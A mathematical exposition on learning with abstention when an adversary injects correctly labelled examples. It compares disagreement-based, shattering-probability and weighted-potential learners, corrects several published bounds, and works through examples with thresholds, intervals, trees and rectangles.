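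The star number is at least the VC dimension, because every shattered set is a star set, but the VC dimension does not limit how large the star number can be. Intervals of length at least w, with points from [0, 1], form a class of intermediate difficulty. Hanneke and Yang showed that the star number of this class lies between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down, so it grows without limit as w approaches 0.

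### Classes on which the rule fails

The class of functions that are 1 at exactly one point of [0, 1] and 0 everywhere else has VC dimension 1, like thresholds, because no function in the class labels two points 1. Its star number is infinite because, for any finite set of points, the class contains a function h₀ that is 0 on the whole set. For each point in the set, another function in the class is 1 at that point and agrees with h₀ on the rest of the set.

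If the clean distribution is uniform, then with probability 1 the draws never repeat and never hit the target's special point. The disagreement-based learner therefore sees only the label 0 and abstains on 10,000 clean examples. A learner willing to risk a single mistake would not abstain on any of them.

Linear classifiers in the plane give a less artificial example. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the clean distribution on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, with the target line running between them. A new point on an arc always sticks out from the sampled points around it, so some line separates it from them and puts it on the same side as the other arc. The learner therefore cannot be certain of the new point's label, however many points it has seen, so the coverage is zero.

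The table gives the worst-case results for five classes over 10,000 rounds. For the two classes with a finite star number, the last column is an upper bound.

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | Expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | at most 18.6 |
| Intervals at least 0.1 long | 2 | 20 to 22 | at most about 156 |
| Functions that are 1 at a single point | 1 | infinite | 10,000 |
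| All intervals | 2 | infinite | 10,000 |
| Linear classifiers in the plane | 3 | infinite | 10,000 |

Some clean distributions are much easier than these. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that if the examples come from a finite mixture of Gaussians in a fixed number of dimensions, then with high probability the disagreement region for linear classifiers shrinks like 1/m, up to powers of log m. Injected examples would only shrink it further. But the adversary in the injection game picks the clean distribution, so a guarantee has to cover the arcs as well.

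A class with an infinite star number can still be easy to learn from random data. Hanneke considered learners that always predict, using any function that fits the data. If the star number is finite, their expected error rate after m examples is at worst of order 1/m. If it is infinite, the worst case rises only to order (log m)/m. For a learner that must never be wrong, however, the worst case with an infinite star number is abstaining on every round.

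*Localization of VC Classes* (2016) relates the star number to a graph that shows where these abstentions come from. Fix n points. The vertices are the labellings that the class can give them, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at a single point. Suppose the target's labelling is one end of an edge, and the point where the two ends differ arrives last. A learner that has seen the other labels can narrow the target's labelling down to those two ends. The disagreement-based learner abstains whichever end is correct, while a learner that predicts according to one end is wrong only if the other is correct.

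For functions with a single 1, the all-zero labelling has n edges, one for each place where the 1 could be. The abstaining learner is therefore uncertain at all n points under this labelling. A learner that always predicts 0 makes no errors if the target has the all-zero labelling, and at most one error, at the point labelled 1, if it has any other. More generally, the star number is the largest number of edges that can meet at one labelling, but Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1994 that a learner can choose its predictions so that it errs on at most d of the edges at any labelling, where d is the VC dimension. Their learner does not solve the injection game, however, because it relies on the points arriving in random order.

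### A learner for unions of intervals

Goel and colleagues use the class of unions of at most k intervals in [0, 1], which has VC dimension 2k, to show the benefit of accepting a little risk. Take k = 2 and suppose the target's second interval is so short that a clean example lands in it with probability one in a million. Until an example from that interval appears, a new point outside the first interval might belong to the second, and a new point inside the first might lie in a narrow gap between two intervals. If the adversary injects nothing and the draws never repeat, the disagreement-based learner therefore has a 99 per cent chance of abstaining on all of the first 10,000 examples.

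The alternative rule uses the nearest earlier example on each side of the new one. If both have the same label, the learner predicts that label. If their labels differ, or if one side has no earlier example, it abstains. For example, suppose the target's intervals are [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.601], and the learner has seen 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 0. It correctly predicts 0 at 0.7. If the adversary then injects 0.6005, the learner wrongly predicts 0. Once it sees the correct label, it has found both intervals and will make no more mistakes.

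The mistake bound is k in the paper's statement but 2k in its proof. Counting how often the labels of the examples seen so far switch between 0 and 1, from left to right, shows that k is correct. Each mistake puts a point between two neighbours with the opposite label, which adds two switches, and no later example can reduce the count. A union of k intervals has at most 2k endpoints, so there can be at most 2k switches and therefore at most k mistakes. An adversary can force all k by first placing 0s on both sides of every interval and then presenting a point inside each one.

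Clean abstentions need more care than before, because injections can now cause them. In the example, suppose 0.62 arrives as a clean draw after 0.5 and 0.7. Without the injection, both its neighbours have label 0, so the learner predicts. If 0.6005 has been injected, the neighbours have different labels, so the learner abstains.

The exchangeability argument still works if we count every clean example on which some set of injections could make the learner abstain. When the new example's neighbours have different labels, an endpoint of the target lies between them, and no other clean example seen so far does. The new example must therefore be the closest clean one to that endpoint on its side. The target has 2k endpoints with two sides each, so at most 4k of any n clean examples can be closest in this way. The leftmost and rightmost clean examples add two more, since they may have no neighbour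 on one side. The chance of a clean abstention is therefore at most (4k + 2)/n, and summing over n up to T bounds the expected number of clean abstentions by about (4k + 2) ln T.

Goel and colleagues state a smaller bound, 2k log T, because they treat each interval as one threshold, although it has two ends. Their constant is too small: with a uniform clean distribution and no injections, the number of abstentions grows like (4k + 2) ln T for a target with k separate intervals inside [0, 1]. The corrected bound is still logarithmic in T. For two intervals and 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most 2 mistakes and abstains on at most 79 clean examples in expectation.

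### Which risks are worth taking

A learner for general classes has to make some predictions that could be wrong, but it cannot do so everywhere. On thresholds, the adversary can ensure that a wrong guess close to the boundary eliminates only an arbitrarily small part of the version space. On unions of intervals, every mistake uses up two of at most 2k label changes.

Edelman and Goel find that the two algorithms the 2023 paper gives for an unknown clean distribution follow the same principle. On each example, the learner should abstain unless a wrong prediction would substantially shrink the version space. Applying this to an arbitrary class requires a way to measure the shrinkage. When the clean distribution is known, the learner can use the probability that the version space shatters several fresh clean examples.

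## When the clean distribution is known

A learner that knows the clean distribution μ can calculate the probability of any event involving fresh clean examples. Goel and colleagues gave the first learner for this case. For any class of VC dimension d, they bounded the learner's mistakes by d² log T and its expected abstentions on clean examples by 6d. Blanchard and colleagues later lowered the mistake bound to order d log T and the abstention bound to 2.

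These bounds hold even for classes with an infinite star number, such as linear classifiers in the plane. On that class, the disagreement-based learner may abstain on every clean example, but over 10,000 rounds the newer learner makes at most 96 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean examples in expectation.

### Why a finite cover fails

The most obvious way to use μ is to replace the class with a finite cover. A cover of accuracy ε is a set of functions such that every function in the class disagrees with some member of the set with probability at most ε on a clean example. If ε is a fixed power of 1/T, a cover of size T^O(d) exists. The halving algorithm, run on this cover, would make on the order of d log T mistakes and never abstain.

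Running halving over a finite cover works on clean data. For thresholds on [0, 1] and the uniform distribution, the 1,000,001 thresholds at multiples of 0.000001 are a cover. One of them lies within 0.0000005 of the target's boundary, so the chance that it disagrees with the target on at least one of 10,000 clean examples is at most 0.5 per cent. If it never disagrees, halving makes at most 19 mistakes.

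Two injected examples can rule out every function in the cover. Suppose the target's boundary is at 0.6000004, and the adversary injects 0.6000002, which has label 0, and 0.6000007, which has label 1. The first rules out every threshold in the cover up to 0.600000, and the second rules out all the others. Infinitely many thresholds in the original class still fit the data, and the adversary can keep presenting points between the two examples and force a mistake on half of them in expectation. A finer cover makes this gap smaller but does not prevent the attack.

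Goel and colleagues reject covers because a cover approximates the class only where clean examples are likely to fall, and the adversary can inject examples elsewhere. If the clean distribution were uniform on [0, 0.5], a single function would cover all thresholds above 0.5, and the learner would have no basis for a prediction when the adversary injected 0.7.

### Shattering probabilities

Goel and colleagues keep the whole class and use μ to measure how much uncertainty is left in the version space V. The k-point shattering probability is

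ρₖ(V) = the probability that V shatters k independent draws from μ.

A list of draws with a repeated point counts as not shattered. For k = 1, the probability of shattering is the probability that a clean example lands in the disagreement region. For k greater than d, it is zero. Injected examples can shrink V, but they don't affect these draws, because the learner samples from μ and not from its history. Five hundred copies of an injected point therefore have the same effect as one.

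The learner compares how much uncertainty each possible label would leave. When the clean distribution is uniform and each function in the class is 1 at exactly one point, ρ₁ stays at 1 while every label is 0 and drops to 0 at the first 1. The learner can therefore safely guess 0, because a wrong guess would bring ρ₁ to 0.

On other classes ρ₁ is too coarse. Take all intervals in [0, 1], again with a uniform clean distribution, and let the first example be 0.1. Whichever label it has, almost any other point could still be inside or outside the target interval, so ρ₁ remains 1. The two labels have different effects on ρ₂, which also starts at 1:

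- If 0.1 has label 1, the target interval contains it. The version space then shatters two draws only if they fall on opposite sides of 0.1, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- If 0.1 has label 0, the version space shatters two draws only if they fall on the same side, which has probability 0.82.

A learner that guesses 0 here and is wrong has reduced ρ₂ from 1 to 0.18.

The idea comes from active learning, where Hanneke (2009, 2012) used the shattering of several points to decide which labels to request. His guarantees were asymptotic and depended on the distribution, while the injection game requires bounds that hold for a fixed horizon and every clean distribution.

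### The level-by-level learner

The 2023 learner works with one value of k at a time, which Goel and colleagues call its level. It starts at k = d. For a new example x, let V₀ and V₁ be the functions in V that give x the label 0 and the label 1. On each round, the learner does the following:

1. It computes ρₖ(V₀) and ρₖ(V₁).
2. If both are at least 0.6 ρₖ(V), it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger of the two values.
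4. When it sees the true label, it removes the functions that contradict it. If ρₖ(V) is now at most T^(−k), it lowers k by 1, and it repeats this check at the new level.

Once k reaches 0, the disagreement region has probability at most 1/T. From then on, the learner abstains exactly inside that region. (The published pseudocode lowers the level at most once per round, but the proof assumes that ρₖ(V) is above T^(−k) throughout level k, so the check has to be repeated.)

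For example, suppose the class is all intervals, T is 10,000, and the learner knows a point inside the target interval. It has narrowed the interval's left end to a gap of width u and the right end to a gap of width v. A single draw has an uncertain label if it lands in either gap, so ρ₁ = u + v. The version space shatters two draws if one lands in each gap, so ρ₂ = 2uv. The learner moves from level 2 to level 1 when 2uv is at most 10⁻⁸, for instance when u = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and v = 0.1.

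At level 1, if a new example falls in the wide gap, one of its possible labels would cut ρ₁ by about half or more, so the learner guesses the other label. If it falls in the narrow gap, neither label changes the wide gap and ρ₁ hardly changes, so the learner abstains. The adversary can inject points in the narrow gap for the rest of the game without causing an error, and a clean example falls there with probability only 1 in 20 million.

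Goel and colleagues compare this rule with testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2022. A testable learner first tests whether its data look as if they came from the distribution it assumes, and it has to be accurate only if they pass. In the injection game, the learner's choice to abstain or predict serves as the test. The limit on clean abstentions ensures that clean examples usually pass, and the limit on mistakes ensures that predictions are reliable when an example passes.

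### Why clean examples rarely cause an abstention

The proof rests on an inequality that connects level k to level k + 1. Fix an example x and a list A of k other points. Then

1[V₀ shatters A] + 1[V₁ shatters A] ≤ 1[V shatters A] + 1[V shatters A together with x].

If neither V₀ nor V₁ shatters A, the left side is 0. If exactly one of them does, V does too, because it contains both. If both do, V shatters both A and the longer list with x added, so both terms on the right are 1. V shatters the longer list because any labelling of it can be produced by a function from V₀ if x should have label 0, or from V₁ if it should have label 1.

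Now let the k points in A be fresh draws from μ, and write σₖ(x) for the probability that V shatters them together with x. Taking averages gives

ρₖ(V₀) + ρₖ(V₁) ≤ ρₖ(V) + σₖ(x).

When the learner abstains at level k, the left side is at least 1.2 ρₖ(V), so σₖ(x) must be at least 0.2 ρₖ(V). On an injected round, the adversary can easily find such an x. On a clean round, x is itself a draw from μ, so x and A together are k + 1 independent draws, and the average of σₖ(x) is exactly ρₖ₊₁(V). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m is at least c with probability at most m/c. The probability of abstaining on a clean round is therefore at most

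ρₖ₊₁(V) / (0.2 ρₖ(V)) = 5 ρₖ₊₁(V) / ρₖ(V).

At level k, the learner has already left level k + 1, so the numerator ρₖ₊₁(V) is at most T^(−(k+1)). The learner has not yet left level k, so ρₖ(V) is above T^(−k). The probability is therefore at most 5/T. At level d, the probability is zero because the class shatters no set of d + 1 points.

Goel and colleagues allow each level to last for all T rounds, which gives 5 expected clean abstentions per level, and they round the total up to 6d. This bound is looser than necessary because the levels share the T rounds. The bound of 5/T per round applies at every level, so the expected total is at most 5 for any d.

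This proof treats each round separately and relies only on a clean example being independent of everything before it, whereas the proof for the disagreement-based learner uses exchangeability. An adaptive adversary can steer the version space into any state, but it cannot influence the next clean draw. The same reasoning covers an adversary that never commits to a target.

### Where the square comes from

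When the learner predicts at level k, at least one restriction has less than 0.6 of the current ρₖ(V), and the learner bets against the smaller one. If it is wrong, the smaller one becomes the new version space. Each mistake therefore multiplies ρₖ by less than 0.6. Since ρₖ starts at 1 or below and the level ends when it reaches T^(−k), there can be at most

1 + k ln T / ln(1/0.6) ≈ 1 + 1.96 k ln T

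mistakes at level k. Adding up the levels from 1 to d gives a total that grows like d² ln T, since 1 + 2 + … + d = d(d + 1)/2.

The number of mistakes the learner can make resets at each level because a small ρₖ does not imply a small ρₖ₋₁. In the example with two gaps, ρ₂ had fallen to 10⁻⁸ while ρ₁ was still 0.1.

The constant in the published bound needs correcting. Goel and colleagues allow 2k log T mistakes at level k, which add up to (d² + d − 2) log T from k = 2 to d. They bound this sum by d² log T, but the sum is larger whenever d > 2. At d = 10, it is 108 log T, while their bound is 100 log T.

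They leave out level 1 on the grounds that the learner makes no mistakes there, although their algorithm applies the 0.6 test at level 1 just as it does at the others. It has to. Thresholds have d = 1, so without level 1 the learner would make no mistakes at all and would have at most 6 expected clean abstentions. But a learner that is never wrong has to abstain about 18 times on 10,000 uniform clean examples. Including level 1 changes the total to (d² + d) log T, which is still of order d² log T. (If the logarithm has base 2, the allowance of 2k log T is generous enough that the stated bound does hold from d = 3 on, except in very short games.)

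Goel and colleagues conjectured that the true dependence on d was linear. They suggested that a learner might achieve it by choosing the level again in each round.

### One potential for all levels

Blanchard and colleagues proved the conjecture with a learner that uses all levels at once. It combines the shattering probabilities into a single number, the weighted potential

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β ρ₁(V) + β² ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V).

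Here ρ₀(V) is 1 if V contains at least one function, and β is a positive number the learner chooses in advance. For a new example x, the learner computes Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁). If both are greater than ¾ Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger potential. It may update V after every label or only after its own mistakes, so it doesn't need the labels of rounds on which it abstains.

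The mistake bound takes only a few lines. The target never leaves the version space, so the potential is always at least 1. At the start, each shattering probability is at most 1, so the potential is at most 1 + β + … + β^d, which is no more than (1 + β)^d. A mistake leaves the learner with the smaller restriction, which has at most ¾ of the previous potential, and no other update can raise the potential. After M mistakes,

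1 ≤ (3/4)^M (1 + β)^d,

and therefore M ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3). This holds in every game, not just on average.

For the abstention bound, multiply the earlier inequality for each level k by β^k and add up all the levels:

Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) ≤ Θ(V) + σ₀(x) + β σ₁(x) + … + β^(d−1) σ_(d−1)(x).

The term σ₀(x) is 1 if both labels are still possible for x and 0 otherwise. There is no term for k = d, because V cannot shatter d + 1 points. If x is a clean draw, the average of each σₖ(x) is ρₖ₊₁(V), so the σ terms together have the average

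ρ₁(V) + β ρ₂(V) + … + β^(d−1) ρ_d(V) = (Θ(V) − 1)/β.

The weights are chosen to make this step work. Each σ term multiplies the weight of level k by the average of level k + 1. The potential contains that same average with a weight β times larger, so the sum of these terms is less than Θ(V)/β.

The learner abstains only if Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) is greater than 1.5 Θ(V), in which case the σ terms must add up to more than half of Θ(V). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this on a clean round is at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most 2T/β.

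With β = T, the learner makes at most d ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3) mistakes, or about 3.5 d ln T, and at most two expected clean abstentions. Raising β lowers the abstention bound much faster than it raises the mistake bound. For T = 10,000, raising β from 10,000 to a million increases the mistake bound from 32d to 48d and lowers the abstention bound from 2 to 0.02, so the learner never abstains on a clean example with probability at least 98 per cent. Lowering β is a poor trade-off, since at β = 100 the mistake bound is 16d but the abstention bound is 200.

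The two gaps at the ends of an interval show how the weighted learner saves mistakes. With β = T, the potential is

1 + T(u + v) + 2T²uv.

Suppose that T is 10,000, v is 0.1, and the adversary keeps presenting the midpoint of the left gap. The weighted learner guesses until u falls below about 0.00005 and then abstains. By then, we expect fewer than one in 10,000 clean examples to land in the gap. The level-by-level learner is still at level 2 and keeps guessing until u is 0.00000005, which is a thousand times smaller, so the adversary can cause about ten more mistakes. At level 2 this learner uses only the product of the two widths, so it needs the extra precision in case the other gap is also very narrow.

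### Thresholds over 10,000 rounds

For thresholds with a uniform clean distribution, the whole calculation fits on one line. If the boundary is known to lie in an interval of width w, the potential is

Θ(V) = 1 + βw.

Take T = 10,000 and β = T. The potential starts at 10,001, and the general bound allows ln(10,001)/ln(4/3) = 32 mistakes.

A new example inside the uncertain interval, which has width w, splits it into parts of widths w₁ and w₂, and the example's label determines which part remains uncertain. The learner abstains if 1 + Tw₁ and 1 + Tw₂ are both greater than ¾(1 + Tw). Since w₁ + w₂ = w, adding the two inequalities gives 2 + Tw > 1.5 + 1.5Tw, which is true only if w < 1/T. The learner therefore always predicts until the interval is narrower than 1/T, which is 0.0001 here, and it predicts the label that would leave the wider part.

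If the eight-round game described earlier began a 10,000-round game, this learner would not abstain in those eight rounds. Updating V after every label, it would get 0.66 and 0.62 wrong. The points 0.52 and 0.59 lie exactly halfway between their nearest labelled neighbours, so its answers there would depend on how it breaks ties.

The learner makes at most 15 mistakes in total, far fewer than 32. Each mistake leaves only the narrower part of the uncertain interval, so the interval shrinks by at least half. After 14 mistakes, its width is at most 0.000061. The learner may still guess at points near either end, but one more mistake there would leave a width of at most 0.000021. At that width it abstains throughout the interval, so it makes no further mistakes.

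Abstentions on clean examples are also rarer than the general bound allows. They can occur only when the example lands in an interval narrower than 0.0001, so fewer than one is expected over 10,000 rounds, compared with about 18 for the disagreement-based learner.

### Comparing the two bounds

At T = 10,000, the weighted learner's linear bound is smaller than the level-by-level learner's bound from d = 3 on, but larger at d = 2. For d = 2, the weighted learner's bound is 64 mistakes, while the published bound for the level-by-level learner is 36, or 56 if level 1 is counted.

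The reversal at d = 2 occurs because the two learners use different thresholds for abstaining. The weighted learner abstains when both restrictions keep more than 0.75 of the potential, while the older learner uses 0.6. With a threshold of 0.6, the proof for the weighted learner gives at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(1/0.6) mistakes and 5T/β expected clean abstentions. The last row of the table uses these bounds with β = T.

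| Learner, T = 10,000 | Mistakes, d = 2 | Mistakes, d = 10 | Expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level by level, as published | 36 | 921 | 12 for d = 2, 60 for d = 10 |
| Level by level, all levels counted | 56 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Weighted potential, threshold 0.75 | 64 | 320 | 2 |
| Weighted potential, threshold 0.6 | 36 | 180 | 5 |

At the same threshold and with the same abstention bound, the weighted learner has a smaller mistake bound than the older learner for every d above 1. For d = 10, its mistake bound is less than a fifth the size. All these numbers are upper bounds, and the threshold example shows that the true worst case can be less than half as large.

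### Whether order d log T is optimal

Blanchard and colleagues call the d log T rate for a known clean distribution optimal, but they don't prove it. Their lower bound applies only to learners that don't know the distribution, as do the lower bounds of Edelman and Goel and of Yu and Blanchard. Goel and colleagues left the optimal rate open.

A short calculation that does not appear in any of the four papers shows that at least the factor log T is necessary. Suppose that the class is thresholds, the clean distribution is uniform on [0, 1], the adversary injects nothing, and the target's boundary is drawn uniformly at random from [0, 1]. The t − 1 labelled examples that the learner has seen before round t divide [0, 1] into t gaps. Given the labels, the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap that contains it, and the expected width of that gap is 2/(t + 1).

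If the next example falls inside this gap, it splits the gap into fractions p and 1 − p. The learner's best answer is the likelier label, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), or 1/4 on average. Abstaining would be worse, because every round is clean and an abstention counts as a full error. The learner's expected error on round t is therefore at least

(1/4) × 2/(t + 1) = 1/(2(t + 1)).

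Summed over T rounds, this is about ½ ln T − 0.2, or 4.4 for T = 10,000. This sum is an average over all positions of the boundary, so every learner must do at least this badly on some target, even if it knows μ and faces no adversary.

The calculation extends to larger d. Divide [0, 1] into d equal segments and let the target have a separate threshold in each. This class has VC dimension d, because it shatters any set with one point in each segment but no set with two points in the same segment. If the thresholds are random and independent, the learner has d separate threshold problems, each with about T/d clean examples. Its expected combined error is at least (d/2) ln(1 + T/(2d)), which is about 31 for d = 10 and T = 10,000. The d log T rate is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the worst case over classes of VC dimension d, provided that T is much larger than d, for instance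 at least d².

Many individual classes are easier. For example, a learner needs to make only one mistake on the class of functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere, however long the game lasts.

Goel and colleagues also hoped to learn whether their game is strictly harder than prediction on purely random data. On random data, the learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth errs on the n-th example with probability at most d/n, so it makes at most about d ln T mistakes over the whole stream. The weighted learner's bound is about 3.5 times that. For the worst classes of each VC dimension, an adversary with unlimited injections can therefore raise the error of a learner that knows μ by at most a constant factor.

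### What the learner has to know

Both learners need very precise information about μ. Edelman and Goel point out that the 2023 result assumes exact answers to any question about the distribution. The most direct way to estimate the necessary probabilities from samples would take T^O(d) clean examples. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the level-by-level learner must detect when a shattering probability falls below 10⁻⁴⁰. The weighted potential needs similar precision, because when β = T, ρ₁₀ = 10⁻⁴⁰ still adds 1 to the potential.

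Blanchard and colleagues expect computing the weighted potential to typically take time exponential in d. Goel and colleagues asked whether any polynomial-time learner exists for half-spaces in this game, even if the clean distribution is Gaussian.

Yu and Blanchard call knowledge of μ a strong assumption in theory and in practice, since standard guarantees for learning from random data don't require it. A hospital's diagnostic system, for example, would need the exact distribution of symptoms among its ordinary patients.

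## Simple classes when the clean distribution is unknown

A learner that does not know the clean distribution can use only the examples it has already seen, and it is not told which of them were injected.

Some classes have enough structure to avoid this difficulty. Goel and colleagues gave learners for every class of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. For a fixed class, both learners have a combined error of order √(T log T). Edelman and Goel later extended the approach to half-planes, where the error grows roughly as T^(2/3). All three results assume full feedback and a fixed target, but allow an adaptive adversary.

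### The tree inside a class of VC dimension 1

*Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (Ben-David, 2015) showed that every class of VC dimension 1 can be described by a tree. Any function f in the class can serve as a reference. A point x comes before a point y if every function in the class that differs from f at y also differs from f at x. This order is a tree, which means that the points before any given point lie on a single line. For every function h in the class, the points where h differs from f form a path that starts at the root.

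To prove this, suppose h differs from f at two points y and z, neither of which comes before the other. Then some function differs from f at y but not at z, and another differs from f at z but not at y. Together with f and h, these two functions produce all four labellings of y and z, so the class has VC dimension at least 2. The same argument shows that the points before a given point x are linearly ordered, because any function that differs from f at x also differs from f at all of them.

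For thresholds with the reference boundary at 0.5, the tree has two branches, one going right from 0.5 and one going left. The threshold at 0.7 differs from the reference between 0.5 and 0.7, and the threshold at 0.3 differs from it between 0.3 and 0.5. For functions that are 1 at exactly one point, the root is the point where the reference is 1, and every other point has its own branch, one step from the root.

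Because the learner knows f, it can rewrite every label as 1 where the target differs from f and 0 where the two agree, and it can convert back. In the new labels, f is 0 everywhere and the target's 1s form a path from the root.

For example, in a small family tree, Ada has four children, Bea, Carl, Dan and Eve, and Bea has three, Fay, Gus and Hal. For each person, the class contains the function that is 1 for that person and their ancestors and 0 for everyone else. It also contains the function that is 0 for everyone, which serves as the reference. If the target is Gus's function, then Ada, Bea and Gus have label 1. Bea's label of 1 implies that Ada's is 1 and that Carl's, Dan's and Eve's are 0, but it doesn't determine the labels of Bea's children. Ben-David points out that a single example, the one labelled 1 that is furthest from the root, is enough to reconstruct all the labels in a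 sample.

### Counting the earlier examples that a label would settle

A learner that knows μ can measure its uncertainty by the probability that a clean example has an open label. If μ is unknown, the obvious substitute is to set aside each earlier example in turn and check whether the others determine its label. When all the examples are drawn from μ, the fraction that fail this check is an unbiased estimate of that probability.

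Injections can ruin the estimate. Suppose Carl has 50 children, all of whom appear in the history with label 0. None of their labels follows from the others, so all 50 fail the check. If the adversary then injects Carl, his label of 0 determines the labels of all his children, so all 50 pass, even though the clean distribution has not changed.

Goel and colleagues avoid this by letting only the 1s determine other labels. Call an earlier example loose if the 1s among the other earlier examples do not determine its label. Carl's 0 then has no effect on whether his children are loose. For a new example x, the learner does the following:

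1. If the version space settles the label of x, it predicts that label.
2. Otherwise, it counts the earlier examples that would still be loose if x had label 0.
3. If the count is at least α, a number chosen in advance, it predicts 0. If not, it abstains.

If the learner predicts 0 and is wrong, the true label determines the label of every example in the count. An example whose label stayed undetermined under both labels of x would form a shattered pair with x, which is impossible when the VC dimension is 1. So the count also measures how much the learner would gain from a mistake. The learner can compute the count using only the reference function and some consistency checks, and the tree is used only in the analysis.

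With α = 3 and Gus's function as the target, a game of eight rounds could go as follows.

| Round | Example | Earlier examples in the count | Learner's answer | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none | abstains | 1 |
| 2 | Carl | Ada | abstains | 0 |
| 3 | Dan | Ada, Carl | abstains | 0 |
| 4 | Eve | Ada, Carl, Dan | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Bea | Ada, Carl, Dan, Eve | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Fay | Bea | abstains | 0 |
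| 7 | Gus | Bea, Fay | abstains | 1 |
| 8 | Hal | not needed, since the label is settled | 0 | 0 |

Ada is in the count in round 2 because, without her own label, she could still have label 0. In round 5, the learner makes its only mistake. Bea's label of 1 settles the labels of Ada, Carl, Dan and Eve, so only Bea could now have label 0 without her own label. The count has to build up again before the learner makes another guess.

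### Attackable examples

The mistake bound comes from counting loose examples. The count starts at 0, is never negative, and rises by at most 1 per round, because a new example may be loose but cannot make an older one loose. Every mistake settles at least α examples, so the learner makes at most T/α mistakes over T rounds, on any sequence of examples. Goel and colleagues state the bound as 2T/α because they do not use the fact that the count starts at 0.

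The analysis of clean abstentions covers everything the adversary could do. An example in a set of clean examples is attackable if the adversary could inject correctly labelled examples that would make the learner abstain on it when it arrives after the rest of the set.

For example, suppose the clean examples are Carl, Dan, Eve and Fay, who all have label 0, and α is again 3. If Fay arrives last and there are no injections, the other three are in her count and the learner predicts 0. But if the adversary has injected Bea with label 1, only Bea is in the count and the learner abstains, so Fay is attackable. Carl is not attackable, because injecting Bea would determine his label, and injecting Ada or more examples with label 0 would not remove anyone from his count.

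No set of clean examples contains more than α attackable ones. The argument starts with the attackable examples labelled 0. None of these comes before another, because the earlier one's label would determine the later one's. Each lies on a branch that leaves the target's path, and v is the one whose branch leaves it nearest the root. The adversary can inject 1s along the target's path only as far as this branching point, because a 1 further out would determine v's label. The other attackable 0s all lie beyond the branching point, so they remain loose and are included in v's count.

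The furthest 1 in the history, if there is one, is also in the count. The learner abstains on v only if the count is below α, so v and the other attackable 0s number at most α, or at most α − 1 if the history contains a 1. The only clean 1 that can be attackable is the furthest one, which brings the total to α at most. (The published proof takes v to be the example whose branch leaves the path furthest from the root. That choice does not work, because the adversary's 1s could then settle the other examples and remove them from the count.)

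The exchangeability argument used for thresholds therefore shows that the i-th clean example is attackable with probability at most α/i. Summing over all clean rounds gives at most α log T expected clean abstentions. The definition of attackable allows for an adversary that knows every clean example, including the one about to arrive, so the same bound holds for adaptive and oblivious adversaries.

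Goel and colleagues' theorem sets α = √T, but its stated bounds of 2√(T log T) mistakes and √(T log T) clean abstentions come from α = √(T/log T), the value used in the proof. For T = 10,000, this value is about 33, and T/α and α log T are both about 300. Raising α to 100 reduces T/α to 100, which lowers the mistake bound, but raises the abstention bound, α log T, to about 920. Yu and Blanchard note that varying α gives a range of trade-offs, with at most 2T^a mistakes and T^(1−a) log T clean abstentions for any a between 0 and 1.

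Many classes are easier than these bounds suggest. On functions that are 1 at a single point, the learner abstains on about the first α distinct examples and then makes at most one mistake. On thresholds with the reference boundary at the right-hand end of the interval, the count for an open point never includes more than one earlier example, so the learner behaves exactly like the disagreement-based learner for any α above 1. However, Edelman and Goel later proved that an error of order √T is unavoidable in the worst case over classes of VC dimension 1.

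### Axis-aligned rectangles

An axis-aligned rectangle in p dimensions labels a point 1 if each of the point's p coordinates lies in a certain range. For example, with p = 2, a rule might call a patient's readings normal if the temperature is between 36.2 and 37.5 degrees and the pulse is between 55 and 95. The class of axis-aligned rectangles has VC dimension 2p.

The learner of Goel and colleagues predicts 0 until it first sees a 1. From then on, it tracks the smallest box that contains all the 1s so far. If every classifier in the version space gives a new point the same label, the learner predicts that label. Otherwise, it counts the earlier examples that support a 0, which are those with at least one coordinate that lies outside the box but no further out than the same coordinate of the new point. It predicts 0 if there are at least α such examples and abstains if there are fewer.

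Suppose that α is 3 and that the normal readings so far span temperatures from 36.4 to 37.0 and pulses from 58 to 80. A new patient has a temperature of 37.3 and a pulse of 70. Three earlier patients had temperatures of 37.1, 37.2 and 37.3, with pulses of 110, 118 and 125, and all had label 0. The labels don't show whether their temperatures were abnormal, since their pulses alone could explain the labels. All three temperatures lie between the edge of the box and the new reading, so the learner predicts 0. This is a mistake, because the upper limit for temperature is 37.5. The box now extends to 37.3 and contains the temperatures of all three earlier patients, so those temperatures can never again support a wrong prediction, although the patients' pulses still can.

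Each wrong prediction of this kind brings at least α coordinates inside the box. There are pT coordinates over T rounds, and once inside the box, a coordinate stays there. The learner therefore makes at most pT/α mistakes, plus one on the first example labelled 1.

A clean example with label 1 can be attackable only if it is the outermost 1 in some direction, so at most 2p of them are attackable. A clean example x with label 0 lies outside the target's rectangle in at least one coordinate. The learner's box never extends beyond that rectangle, so any clean example between the rectangle and x in that coordinate supports a 0. x can be attackable only if there are fewer than α such examples, so it must be among the α nearest to the rectangle on that side. The rectangle has 2p sides, so at most 2pα examples with label 0 are attackable.

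With α = √(T/log T), the expected combined error is of order p√(T log T). For two coordinates and 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most about 600 mistakes, and at most 136 of the clean examples are attackable at any time.

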